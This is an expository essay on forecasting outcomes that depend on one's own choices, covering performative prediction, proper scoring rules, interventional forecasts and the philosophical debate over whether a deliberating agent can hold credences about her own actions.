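# Forecasting outcomes that depend on your own choices, and what AI advisors should report

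## The question and the concepts it needs

Forecasting an outcome that depends on your own choices is a problem in decision theory, economics, statistics and, more recently, the design of AI systems built to make predictions. Most forecasting theory was developed for events the forecaster cannot influence. A meteorologist who gives rain a 30% chance does not affect whether it rains, so anyone can judge the forecast later by checking whether it did. A finance minister who forecasts next year's deficit can influence the outcome, because she will also write next year's budget.

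*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would set off economic activity and so change the outcome. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible.

### One question, three people

Suppose a government has promised to insulate 200,000 homes within three years, and someone asks: will this programme meet its target?

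An academic who has studied similar programmes in other countries could answer the question as an outside observer. She looks at how many of them met their targets, adjusts for what is unusual about this one, and arrives at 60%. If she keeps the forecast private, it has no effect on the programme. Once a newspaper prints it, firms that install insulation may use it to decide whether to hire, and homeowners may use it to decide whether to apply, so the forecast becomes one of the causes of the outcome. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made this distinction between private and public predictions in 1954. A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it forecasts.

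The minister in charge has yet to decide whether to top up the budget halfway through, and the programme's outcome depends largely on that decision. She can read the academic's evidence too, but it does not settle her question, because she would partly be forecasting her own decision.

An advisor who speaks to the minister before she decides does not make the choice and need not publish anything. The advisor influences the outcome only through the minister, who has the power to act. Suppose the advisor gives the programme a 30% chance of meeting its target, and the minister is alarmed and increases the budget. If the programme then meets its target, the forecast looks poor, but it may have been very useful to her.

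Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models advisors, whether people or machines, as forecasters whose predictions can change the outcome, and points out that the standard model of forecasting leaves this out. An advisor may also care what the minister decides. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) treats that case, in which the expert has a reason to misreport to steer the decision maker towards the option the expert prefers. Self-interest is a separate problem from influence, because an advisor who does not care about insulation still influences the minister's decision.

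The influence is also not obviously something to get rid of. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, observes that people consult an oracle (here, an AI system that only answers questions) because they want the answer to inform them and so influence what they do. An advisor whose forecasts never changed a decision would not be worth consulting.

A forecaster can choose the outcome, influence it by publishing a forecast, or influence it by advising someone who chooses. The minister chooses, so the point that matters most depends on her own decision rather than on anyone else's reaction. Someone who publishes a forecast has to estimate how a crowd of readers will react, which is hard but is at least a question about other people. An advisor has to estimate how one person will react while that person is still deciding, partly on the basis of the advice.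 One person can be in more than one of these positions, as the minister is if she announces on television that the programme will succeed.

### Credence, calibration and scoring

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. For example, a person who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology*). Most theorists who work with credences hold that they should obey the rules of probability. If exactly one of several possibilities must be true, for instance, a person's credences in them should add up to 1.

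One traditional argument for this uses betting. If your credence in a claim is 0.75, you should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true. Someone with a credence of 0.75 that the programme will meet its target and 0.30 that it won't would pay $75 for a ticket on success and $30 for a ticket on failure. They would spend $105 in all and collect $100 whatever happens. Belief and betting are less closely linked than the argument needs (some people hate gambling and would refuse a good bet), but the link gives the numbers a practical meaning.

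Calibration is a property of a forecaster's record. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen, and likewise for her other numbers. If one event to which she gave a 30% chance happens, that shows very little about her calibration. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. It did rain more often when they gave higher probabilities, but they needed to adjust those probabilities to match how often it rained.

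Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A better measure also includes how well the forecasts distinguish wet days from dry ones.

Brier was also concerned that forecasters learn to report whatever number they expect to score well instead of what they think. The solution Brier proposed is now called the Brier score. To compute its simplest form for a yes-or-no event, you take the forecast *p*, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

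Suppose the academic's true credence in the programme's success is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Rounding up to 0.9 to sound decisive gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Retreating to a safe 0.5 also gives 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30. The pattern is general. For a credence *q* and a report *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

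The last term measures how uncertain the event is, and her report can't change it. She controls only (*p* − *q*)², which reaches its minimum of zero when she reports exactly what she believes.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome expects to do best by reporting her true credence. It is strictly proper if she expects every other report to do worse. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and result, not its square, the academic with a credence of 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 from reporting honestly and 0.30 from claiming certainty, so she would expect to do best by exaggerating.

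The Brier score also rewards discrimination. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale above. On that scale, ten actual forecasts scored 0.19 over a stretch in which it rained three times, while forecasting 30% on all ten occasions would have scored a worse 0.42. Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that developers train current large language models on the same quantity with the sign reversed.

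All of this treats *q* as a fixed number. The proof that honesty is best compares different reports while holding the chance of the event fixed, so it doesn't apply if the report itself changes that chance. The early theorists knew they were assuming this. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note that a 1956 paper by John McCarthy explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. The assumption is harmless for rain forecasts, but the minister's advisor routinely violates it.

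### What happens if she does it, and what her doing it would change

Both the minister and her advisor will want to forecast how likely success is with a budget top-up and how likely it is without one. This question has two readings, which can have quite different answers.

Suppose a record covers 100 past programmes. Installers were plentiful in half and scarce in the rest. Ministers mostly topped up budgets when there were enough installers to spend the money on.

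| Installers | Budget | Programmes | Met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Topped up | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Plentiful | Not topped up | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Scarce | Topped up | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Scarce | Not topped up | 40 | 12 (30%) |

Of the 50 programmes with a top-up, 36 (72%) met their targets, compared with 19 (38%) of the 50 without. These percentages are conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome given that an option is taken, treating the choice as evidence about the world. An observer who knows nothing about the supply of installers should forecast 72% after hearing that the minister has topped up the budget, because the top-up is also evidence about that supply.

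But the money accounted for less than a third of the gap between 72% and 38%. Within each half of the record, programmes with a top-up had only ten more successes per hundred than programmes without one. If someone outside the process had imposed a top-up on every programme, whatever the state of the labour market, the success rate would have been midway between 80% and 40%, which is 60%. If someone had forbidden top-ups altogether, it would have been midway between 70% and 30%, which is 50%. Both figures assume that the supply of installers was the only thing that influenced both the ministers' choices and the results. They are interventional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if an option were imposed from outside, written P(outcome | do(option)).

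The do( ) notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* explains it with the example of stained fingers, which are a good predictor of lung cancer because they are a sign of smoking, although scrubbing off the stains would not change the risk. A randomised trial would measure the interventional probability, provided everyone in the trial followed their random assignment.

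The gap disappears if the forecaster knows the circumstances. Someone who knows that installers are plentiful forecasts 80% with a top-up on either reading. So the distinction matters most when the person choosing knows something the forecaster doesn't, which is often the case when the forecaster is an advisor.

### Forecasts that move their targets

A reaction function *f* gives the probability *f*(*p*) that an event would have if the forecast *p* were announced. For rain, the function is constant, because announcing a forecast doesn't change the chance of rain.

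For the insulation programme, the reaction function might slope upwards. Suppose that *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, because firms hire when they expect the programme to go well. If the academic publishes 80%, the true chance becomes 68%, so her forecast was too high. If she publishes 20%, the chance becomes 32%, so it was too low. If she publishes 50%, the chance is 50%. That forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct once announced. It is a fixed point of the reaction function, where *f*(*p*) = *p*. Heitzig writes of reaction functions and self-consistency, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "response function", and Boeken and colleagues call a self-consistent forecast correct.

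Oesterheld and colleagues use self-consistency as their standard of honesty for forecasters who influence the outcome. Their reason is that if the reported probability *p* can be far from *f*(*p*), the actual chance once *p* is reported, a reader who hears 30% learns almost nothing about the actual chance, even if the forecaster sincerely believed 30% before she reported it.

A forecast is self-fulfilling when announcing it helps to make it come true. Naito and Shirado (2026) produced a small example in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first box always held a dollar. The second held three dollars if an AI had supposedly predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. In one study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each. The predictions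 were not real forecasts, since one group was always shown "both boxes" and the other was always shown the opposite. Over the five rounds, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people in the "both boxes" group increasingly took both. Some of that is probably learning, since the second box was always empty for that group and leaving the dollar earned them nothing. Even so, someone who saw only the share of correct predictions would have thought the AI was improving.

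A self-defeating forecast, by contrast, leads people to act in ways that make it wrong. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases leads policymakers to order social distancing, which prevents the rise. Their simplified version has no self-consistent forecast, because announcing any probability makes it wrong. Policymakers order distancing whenever the announced chance of a wave is above one half. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always arrives. Announcing a 90% chance therefore reduces the true chance to zero, while announcing 30% leads to no distancing and makes the wave certain.

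The problem there comes more from the sudden jump at one half than from people reacting against the forecast. If the response were gradual, say *f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*, a forecast of 60% would be self-consistent, because *f*(0.6) = 0.6. Grunberg and Modigliani, and in the same year Herbert Simon, showed that a reaction function without jumps always has at least one self-consistent forecast, and it may have several.

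The forecaster can also avoid the Covid-19 problem without a gradual response, by announcing both the chance of a wave with distancing (zero) and the chance without it (one). Both numbers stay correct whatever the policymakers do, because in this example the forecast affects the wave only through their decision about distancing. If people also chose to stay at home after reading the forecast, the numbers might be wrong.

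In practice, it can be hard to know even which way a reaction function slopes. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) discusses a teacher who warns students that they may fail. The warning can get them to study, but if the teacher gives too many false warnings, the students stop believing them, and they might have studied more if the teacher had said nothing.

### Two debates

Philosophers disagree about whether someone in the minister's position, who is still deliberating, can have act credences, or can rationally have them. Act credences are credences about which of the options now before her she will choose. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, holds that she can have them. Several others defend the crowding-out thesis, according to which deliberation leaves no room for such credences.

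The statistical debate, known in machine learning as performative prediction, is about what to aim for when a forecast or model changes the data later used to test it. One aim is a performatively stable model, which is the best fit to the data its own use produces. Another is a performatively optimal model, which scores best when each model is tested on the data its own use would produce.

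## Choosing red or white wine: can you have a credence about your own choice?

A diner is choosing between red and white wine. The waiter, who has served her many times, is 70% confident that she will order red, and her husband is 80% confident. Neither credence seems odd. Hájek uses a choice like this to ask whether the diner herself, while still deciding, can be 70% confident that she will order red.

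The crowding-out thesis is that she can't have a credence about which wine she will order while she is deliberating. Most of its defenders accept that she could have had one this afternoon, and that her credence in her choice will be close to 1 once she has decided.

### What the thesis rules out

The claim that a deliberating diner can't have a credence about her own order may mean several things. The boldest version is that nothing in her mind could count as such a credence. A more cautious version is that she can't rationally have one, which leaves open whether she could have one irrationally. Hájek mainly attacks the cautious version. Anyone who accepts the bold version must also accept the cautious one, because if she can't have a credence at all, she can't have one rationally.

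Another claim is about decision models, which are formal descriptions of a choice, with numbers for how likely the possible outcomes are and how much the person wants them. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, holds that an adequate model must not contain probabilities for the options themselves. This could be true even if people do have such credences, since a good model can leave out real features of what it describes. But Spohn also writes that almost anyone would find it absurd to suppose that people have probabilities for things under their own control, so Hájek reads him as making the stronger claims as well.

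In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes a weak thesis, that a person who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that she gives them no probabilities at all. The weak thesis is fairly easy to believe, because a diner who is already certain that she will order red seems to have nothing left to decide. The strong thesis is controversial, and it would rule out even a 70% credence.

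Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts the strong thesis but thinks Rabinowicz has misstated the weak one. The diner can be certain that she will order one wine or the other, and a probability of 0 isn't always the same as certainty that something won't happen. For example, it is logically possible for the share of heads in an endless series of fair coin tosses not to settle at half, even though the probability of this is 0. In Levi's version, a person who is choosing must regard each of her options as something she might really do.

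Even the strong thesis allows some forecasts. The diner can think that she has a 40% chance of a headache if she orders red and a 10% chance if she orders white, without any credence about which she will order. The thesis also allows the waiter's 70% forecast. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), however, considers the claim that nobody, including an outside observer, can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she doesn't choose at random.

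### Bets on your own order

Spohn and Levi both argue from the link between credence and betting. The diner's betting rate is the highest price she would pay for a ticket, divided by the payout. On the traditional view, this rate equals her credence.

Dinner with red is worth $10 to her and dinner with white is worth $8, so she would normally order red. Suppose someone offers her a ticket that costs *C* and pays *S* if she orders white. If she buys it and orders white, she ends up with 8 + *S* − *C*, compared with 10 if she declines it and orders red, so the ticket is worth buying whenever *S* − *C* is more than 2.

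| Price *C* | Payout *S* | Price ÷ payout | Net gain | White plus the ticket | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | 0.67 | $5 | $13 | Yes |
| $2 | $3 | 0.67 | $1 | $9 | No |
| $97 | $100 | 0.97 | $3 | $11 | Yes |
| $1 | $2.50 | 0.40 | $1.50 | $9.50 | No |

She buys one of the tickets priced at two thirds of the payout and refuses the other. She pays $97 for a ticket with a $100 payout but turns down one that costs only 40% of its payout. If she were betting on a horse, paying $97 would show that she was almost certain it would win. No single credence in "I'll order white" fits these choices. Spohn concludes that her willingness to bet depends only on what she stands to gain. If she had a credence, she should be willing to bet whenever the odds were good enough, but here the odds make no difference.

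Rabinowicz points out that this works only if the diner is certain she will order white once she has bought the ticket. Suppose she is 95% sure, because she might absent-mindedly ask for her usual. If she buys the $97 ticket and then orders red, she ends up with 10 − 97 = −87. Buying it therefore has an expected value of 0.95 × 11 − 0.05 × 87 = 6.10, so she should refuse it. The $10 ticket is still worth buying, at 0.95 × 13 + 0.05 × 0 = 12.35. So whether she should buy a ticket depends on its price as well as the gain. Spohn could reply that a rational diner is certain to do whatever pays best. But if she is certain of that and can work out what pays best, she is also certain what she will order, which contradicts the weak thesis.

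Rabinowicz then repairs the argument so that it only requires the diner to think she will probably order white if she buys the ticket. Before anyone offers her the ticket, she thinks she is unlikely to order white. Once she hears the offer, she expects to buy the ticket and order white, so her credence in white jumps. A betting rate is supposed to be a standing willingness to bet that exists before any offer is made, so it can't be the same thing as a credence that the offer changes.

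The repaired argument would also rule out credences about future choices, which most defenders of the thesis, including Levi, want to allow. If someone offers the diner a ticket today on what she will drink next Tuesday, that offer also changes what she is likely to drink, so by the same reasoning she could have no credence about it. Spohn's 1977 paper argues that such apparent credences about choices are really about the situations one will face. When Spohn says he is unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, he means that he is unlikely to face a situation in which shorts would be the best thing to wear, such as a very warm day or an offer of 1,000 marks. This is plausible for shorts but less so for the wine, because the diner may know exactly what she will be offered on Tuesday and still not know which she will pick.

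Suppose a diner buys a ticket that pays out if she orders white wine on Tuesday, and forgets it as soon as she has bought it. The ticket would give her no reason to order white, so the price she would pay for it could still measure her credence about Tuesday's order. A defender of the thesis that a deliberating diner has no credences about her options can add that this doesn't work for tonight's order, because if she decides on the ticket and the wine together, she has no time to forget. Rabinowicz grants this. He accepts that the thesis holds if credences simply are betting rates, but he rejects that assumption.

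A bet can affect the outcome it is about, and then it can't measure the credence someone had before the bet. Hájek, for example, is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he can picture himself at five in the morning, pounding the pillow. That doesn't mean he had no credence about falling asleep before the bet. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, similarly complains that Levi's arguments depend on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

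Rabinowicz describes a bet that could measure the diner's credence that she will order red. She agrees to a price for a ticket that pays $10 if she orders red, without knowing whether she will have to buy the ticket or sell it. Because she doesn't know which, the agreement gives her no reason to order either wine. Suppose her credence in red is 0.7. At a price of $7, she expects to break even whether she buys or sells. At $6, she would expect to gain a dollar as the buyer but lose a dollar as the seller. If she is cautious and judges each agreement by the worse of its two sides, she will accept only the $7 price, which reveals her credence.

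Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely that ignorant about which side of a bet they will be on. The result also depends on the rule the diner uses when she has no probabilities to go on, and under Levi's own rule she would turn the agreement down. The agreement still shows that a credence about one's own choice could have some connection with betting, but it isn't a practical way to find out what a diner thinks she'll order.

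### Levi's combined options

In Levi's own betting argument, the diner decides about the ticket and the wine at once. Suppose a ticket on red pays $10 and costs $9.99. Red with the ticket is then worth $10.01, red without it $10, white without it $8, and white with it −$1.99, so red with the ticket is best. Even if the ticket cost $10, red with the ticket would be no worse than red alone. Her betting rate for red is therefore 1, and coherence requires her rate for white to be 0. If credences are betting rates, she is certain that she will order red. Levi says the same happens whenever one option is better than the other, however small the difference.

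This certainty is odd, because the same diner would pay $97 for the $100 ticket on white in the table above, although her rate for white is supposed to be 0. Both bets seem to show what she can bring about for money rather than what she expects to do.

Rabinowicz objects that a diner may be willing to take a package without being willing to take each part alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate unless he is sure he will swerve. Similarly, a diner with any doubt about ordering red shouldn't pay $10 for a ticket that pays at most $10.

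Levi replies that such doubts have no place in the example. Something is an option for a person only if she is sure that she will do it if she chooses it, and "buy the ticket and order red" is by assumption one of the diner's options. If she considers the ticket by itself and wonders whether she will order red, she is no longer deliberating about the wine but predicting her order as an onlooker would, which the thesis allows. Levi therefore thinks that Rabinowicz's objection supports him.

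Levi seems right about the package. But he also says that a betting rate measured while the diner is choosing doesn't reveal how likely she thinks she is to order red, and Rabinowicz agrees. Rabinowicz thinks, though, that she may have a credence that her bets don't reveal, while Levi thinks a credence is useless unless it can help her work out which options or bets are worth taking.

### Certain to choose well

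Levi also uses the betting result to argue about what principles of rational choice are for. Call an option admissible if those principles don't rule it out. For a diner who prefers red, only red is admissible. The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Principles of rational choice should sometimes rule something out. At least some of the time, a person should have available options that aren't admissible.
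2. Suppose the diner has credences about what she will order, and they are also her betting rates.
3. Then, by the argument about combined options, she must be certain that she will choose an admissible option.
4. By the weak thesis, an option is available to her only if she isn't certain that she won't choose it.
5. So white isn't available to her. Everything available is admissible, and the principles of choice have nothing left to rule out.

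Levi avoids this result by dropping the assumption that she has such credences. The argument also applies when no single option is best. If she likes red and white equally and rosé less, the same reasoning makes her certain that she will order red or white, so rosé is no longer one of her options.

Hájek questions almost every step. If the diner likes two wines equally and nothing else is on offer, both are admissible, but she still has a real choice. She might decide to settle it by tossing a fair coin, and before the toss she should be 50% confident that she will choose each wine.

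He also doubts that rational people must be certain of their own rationality. Whether the diner will choose well is a fact about her, and her evidence is unlikely to remove every doubt about it. She may remember ordering badly before. Even if she is sure she would choose rationally now, she may not be sure she will still be rational when the waiter comes.

Even if the diner were certain that she would choose the better wine, she might not yet know which one that is, and deliberating is partly how she finds out. Until she finishes, white remains a serious possibility, even though she is sure she won't make a mistake. Levi might reply that an ideally rational diner sees the answer at once. In that case, Hájek says, her rationality prevents her from deliberating at all.

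Another problem is that "available" can mean two things. Restaurants in Hájek's examples also serve shots of petrol. The diner is certain that she won't order one, but she is able to, so in the ordinary sense the petrol is available to her. Levi calls an option available if she hasn't ruled out taking it. In that sense, it seems less worrying if every available option is admissible, because once she has rejected white, she can still use the principles of choice to confirm that she was right to.

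Levi has an answer to the charge of smugness. He derives the diner's certainty of her own rationality from the betting result and the identification of credence with betting rates, rather than assuming it. In a footnote to his 2007 paper, he says he always meant the argument to depend on that identification, though earlier versions hadn't said so. Stating this premise makes the argument clearer but also easier to reject. Anyone persuaded by the insomnia example will reject step 2, and then nothing supports step 3.

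By 2007, Levi writes that the diner could have credences about her own options, but that for the purposes of deliberation they would be a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that affects nothing. He is no longer claiming that such credences are incoherent, so his argument, as he now describes it, doesn't support the stronger claim that she can't have them at all. Whether they are useless is a separate question, which Spohn also raised.

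### Evidence about yourself

The betting arguments do little to explain why predicting your own choice might feel wrong. The philosopher Huw Price offers a more direct reason, which is that while the diner is choosing, there is no evidence from her point of view about what she will choose. He distinguishes this from Judea Pearl's view that there is evidence but she should ignore it.

Price takes the idea from Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s worked out how to measure credences from people's choices. An onlooker, or the diner herself looking back tomorrow, can treat her order as a sign of what came before it. But Ramsey wrote that for the person choosing, "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". He meant that she can regard her choice as affecting the future but not as evidence about the past.

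Hájek replies that she usually has plenty of evidence. She knows what she ordered on other evenings, as the waiter does, and she can also feel herself leaning slightly towards red, which he can't. Even if she had no evidence, she could still have a credence. Someone who comes to a fork in a maze, with nothing to favour left or right, might reasonably start out 50% confident of taking each path.

The diner's past orders seem to remain evidence when she picks up the menu, but she may be using them in the wrong way. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who has come into some money and says that he will gamble it away. He agrees that spending it on repairs would be better, but says he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. His evidence may be excellent, yet he seems to be avoiding responsibility by speculating about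 a decision that is his to make. That is a fault in his attitude to the decision, and it doesn't show that he lacks evidence or that his prediction is wrong.

Price's second argument is that the person deliberating has a special authority about what she will do, which overrides anyone's prediction, including her own. Hájek replies that if the diner has this authority, the waiter, rather than the diner, should hesitate to assign a credence to her choice. This reply works if her authority is a kind of extra information, but perhaps it isn't. If she can simply decide to order white, a prediction that she will order red doesn't constrain her in the way that a weather forecast might constrain her beliefs about rain.

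Joyce accepts much of what Price says about authority but thinks that an agent still has credences about her own acts while she deliberates. He argues that her beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling. If the diner comes to believe that she is deciding on red, and she does what she decides, she will order red and the belief will be true. As she compares the wines, her confidence that she will decide on red rises when red looks better and falls when it looks worse. Joyce says this isn't wishful thinking, because becoming more confident gives her more evidence that she will order red.

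Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote a later statement of Joyce's view, which he calls the evidential autonomy thesis. On this view, someone who sees herself as free doesn't have to match her beliefs about what she will do to her prior evidence while she is deliberating. If the diner has ordered red on 19 of her last 20 visits, she can still become confident that she will order white by finding that she prefers it tonight. This freedom covers only the choice she is making now. To predict her order next Tuesday, she has to rely on her record, as anyone else predicting it would.

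Joyce's lecture slides, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009), distinguish what the diner's credences about her choice mean during and after deliberation. During deliberation, they are predictions. She assumes that finding red better than she expected will make her more motivated to order it, that her current motives indicate what they will be when she has finished thinking, and that she will probably act on them. After deliberation, her credences measure how strongly she is drawn to each wine. If she ends up liking the wines equally, she might be 60% confident of choosing red without thinking it is better.

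Even if a belief would make itself true, a person isn't necessarily entitled to adopt it regardless of the evidence. Liu and Price imagine a coin with a sentence on each side, one announcing heads and the other tails. Whichever sentence lands face up will be true, but any bias in the coin is still evidence about how it will land. So self-fulfilment can't be enough to explain why the diner may set her past orders aside. In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Fernandes (2016) objects that accounts such as Joyce's rely on a flawed notion of justification. She also argues that they would, unexpectedly, give people the same freedom over some beliefs that they form in response to evidence.

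### Credences that vanish at dinner

Hájek thinks the thesis would have unwelcome consequences even if its defenders had better arguments. Suppose that at five o'clock the diner is 50% confident of ordering red. At seven she opens the menu and starts to deliberate, and according to the thesis she loses that credence. At ten past seven she decides on red and gains a new credence close to 1.

This conflicts with conditionalization, the standard rule for changing credences. Under that rule, when you learn something, your new credence in any claim should equal your earlier credence in it conditional on what you learned. Opening the menu may teach the diner nothing she didn't expect, so the rule gives her no reason to drop her 50%. And if the 50% is gone, the rule can't produce the credence she has afterwards. Rabinowicz also points out that at seven o'clock she still has the evidence behind her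 five o'clock credence, and may remember exactly how she arrived at it.

The thesis also conflicts with the Reflection Principle, according to which your credence now should equal the average of the credences you expect to have later, weighted by how likely you think each is. At five, the diner knows that at seven she will have no credence about choosing red, so she has nothing to average. By this principle she shouldn't have a credence at five either, but defenders of the thesis allow her one.

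The gap also extends to other events tied to the choice. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. A credence that she will be worried would also be a credence that he will go to Iraq, so he can't have either while he is deciding. If he has a twin who he is sure will make the same choice, he can't have a credence about the twin's choice. He also can't have one about what he will choose for dinner next Tuesday if he expects to make the same choice then as tonight.

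An exact match isn't necessary. Spohn himself showed in 1977 that if an event *E* is more likely given one act *A* than without it, a credence in *E* fixes a credence in *A*:

P(*A*) = [P(*E*) − P(*E* | not *A*)] / [P(*E* | *A*) − P(*E* | not *A*)].

This matters more for the minister with the insulation programme than for the diner. Suppose she knows that installers are plentiful, so she gives the programme an 80% chance of meeting its target with a budget top-up and a 70% chance without one. If she also gives it a 77% chance overall, she is committed to a credence of (0.77 − 0.70) / (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.7 that she will top up the budget. According to the strong thesis, she can't have that credence while she is deciding, so she can't have the 77% either. She can still keep both conditional forecasts and say that the overall chance is between 70% and 80%.

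Hájek finds this implausible and gives several cases in which the gap in the diner's credences looks arbitrary. She surely thinks she is more likely to order red than to order red followed by port, and much more likely to do that than to order petrol. If she can compare her options like this, it is odd that she can't assign them probabilities. Or if you studied someone's tastes and habits closely, became 70% confident of what she would choose, and then discovered that she was you, it would be strange for your credence to disappear at that moment.

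He also considers what happens if an expert gives you a probability for your own choice. You would normally adopt an expert's probability as your credence, but the thesis rules this out here. If the minister's advisor tells her there is a 70% chance she will top up the budget, the thesis requires her to have no credence about whether she will, however much she trusts him.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps in credence like these are familiar. (DARC is Hájek's acronym for the thesis.) Before lunch, a detective called Marple is 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence, then paces the garden working out what it means. It would be misleading to say she is still 75% confident, and she hasn't yet reached a new figure. If she thinks a guilty butler would probably strike again, she also has no settled credence in another murder. Real people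 take time to update, and a theory that can't accommodate this is too idealised.

The comparison makes the gaps less alarming, but it isn't exact, because Marple has learned something and the diner may only have opened the menu. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and use another argument to explain it. The length of the gap also matters. Ten minutes without a credence about wine does no harm, but a minister may deliberate over a budget for months, and on this view she would have no overall forecast for her own programme during that time.

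Vavova, another of Hájek's critics, describes the thesis as a claim about whether it is rational to take predictions about your own choice into account when deliberating. The thesis, described this way, is compatible with having such predictions.

### A phone in the pocket

Liu and Price think much of the dispute comes from people using "credence" and "agent" in different ways. They support this with two models.

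The first is Ramsey's model, in which a credence is a pattern in someone's choices between gambles. To find the diner's credence in rain, you offer her a series of gambles that pay one thing if it rains and another if it doesn't, and see which she accepts. Liu and Price compare the gambles to a bank of switches that she can set on or off. The settings reveal her credences about everything other than the switches. To find her credence that she will turn on a particular switch, you would have to offer her a gamble on it, but that gamble would just reward her for turning it on or leaving it off. So in Ramsey's model she has no credence about a choice she is now making, and the crowding-out thesis is true.

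In the second model, the diner has a phone with a digital assistant, Siri. Siri has access to her restaurant bookings, purchases and Facebook likes, and keeps updating a probability for each thing she might do. The model uses Siri's probabilities wherever Ramsey's method doesn't give the diner a credence. The diner and phone together therefore have a credence about tonight's wine even while the diner is choosing, so the thesis is false in this model. Which of the two models is more correct depends on how we define an agent.

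Liu and Price treat the disagreement between Joyce and Levi in the same way. For Ramsey, deciding on red produces an intention, and the belief that she will order red comes afterwards. For Joyce, that belief is part of the intention. Both accept that she settles what she will drink by choosing and not by examining her record, so Liu and Price think the two disagree mainly about what to call a belief.

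They explain why choosing works like this with the philosopher Richard Moran's account of transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your mind. If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you search your memory for evidence about yourself. Your present belief is transparent in the sense that you answer the question about your mind by answering a question about the weather. Moran thinks choices are similar. The diner answers "What am I going to drink?" by asking which wine would be better, and she knows the answer because she has decided.

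Liu and Price illustrate this with the example of a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He answers the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. His predictions keep turning out wrong, so after a week she sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it today. He can't treat these as separate questions, because once he is deciding about today's toast, being asked what he expects to order only prompts him to decide again.

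There could be ordinary reasons for this, such as that he can't think about two things at once or that his expectations are changing too fast to be worth reporting. Liu and Price think the deeper reason is that deciding is a different way of finding out what you will do, and it replaces examining evidence about yourself. Siri could predict his order while he makes up his mind, but Siri isn't responsible for what he orders, so on Moran's view Siri isn't part of him as an agent.

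This explains the mistake made by the friend who predicted that he would gamble away his money. He predicted what he would do when he should have decided what to do. The same point also explains why "I'll probably order red, so I should order red" is bad reasoning, as Joyce and Levi already agree. If the diner's expectation is supposed to come from her decision, she can't use it to make that decision.

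It settles less about whether she has the credence. Suppose she knows that she has ordered red on 19 of her last 20 visits. She still knows this while she reads the wine list. Liu and Price allow that she may keep a record of an earlier credence while she deliberates. They doubt only that it is still a credence in the full sense, because it no longer plays its usual role. In a 2015 talk, Price suggested that a deliberating agent may have "muted" credences, which are disconnected from her decision. Hájek welcomes this as a retreat, since a muted credence is still a credence. So far, the two sides do seem to disagree only about how to use the word "credence".

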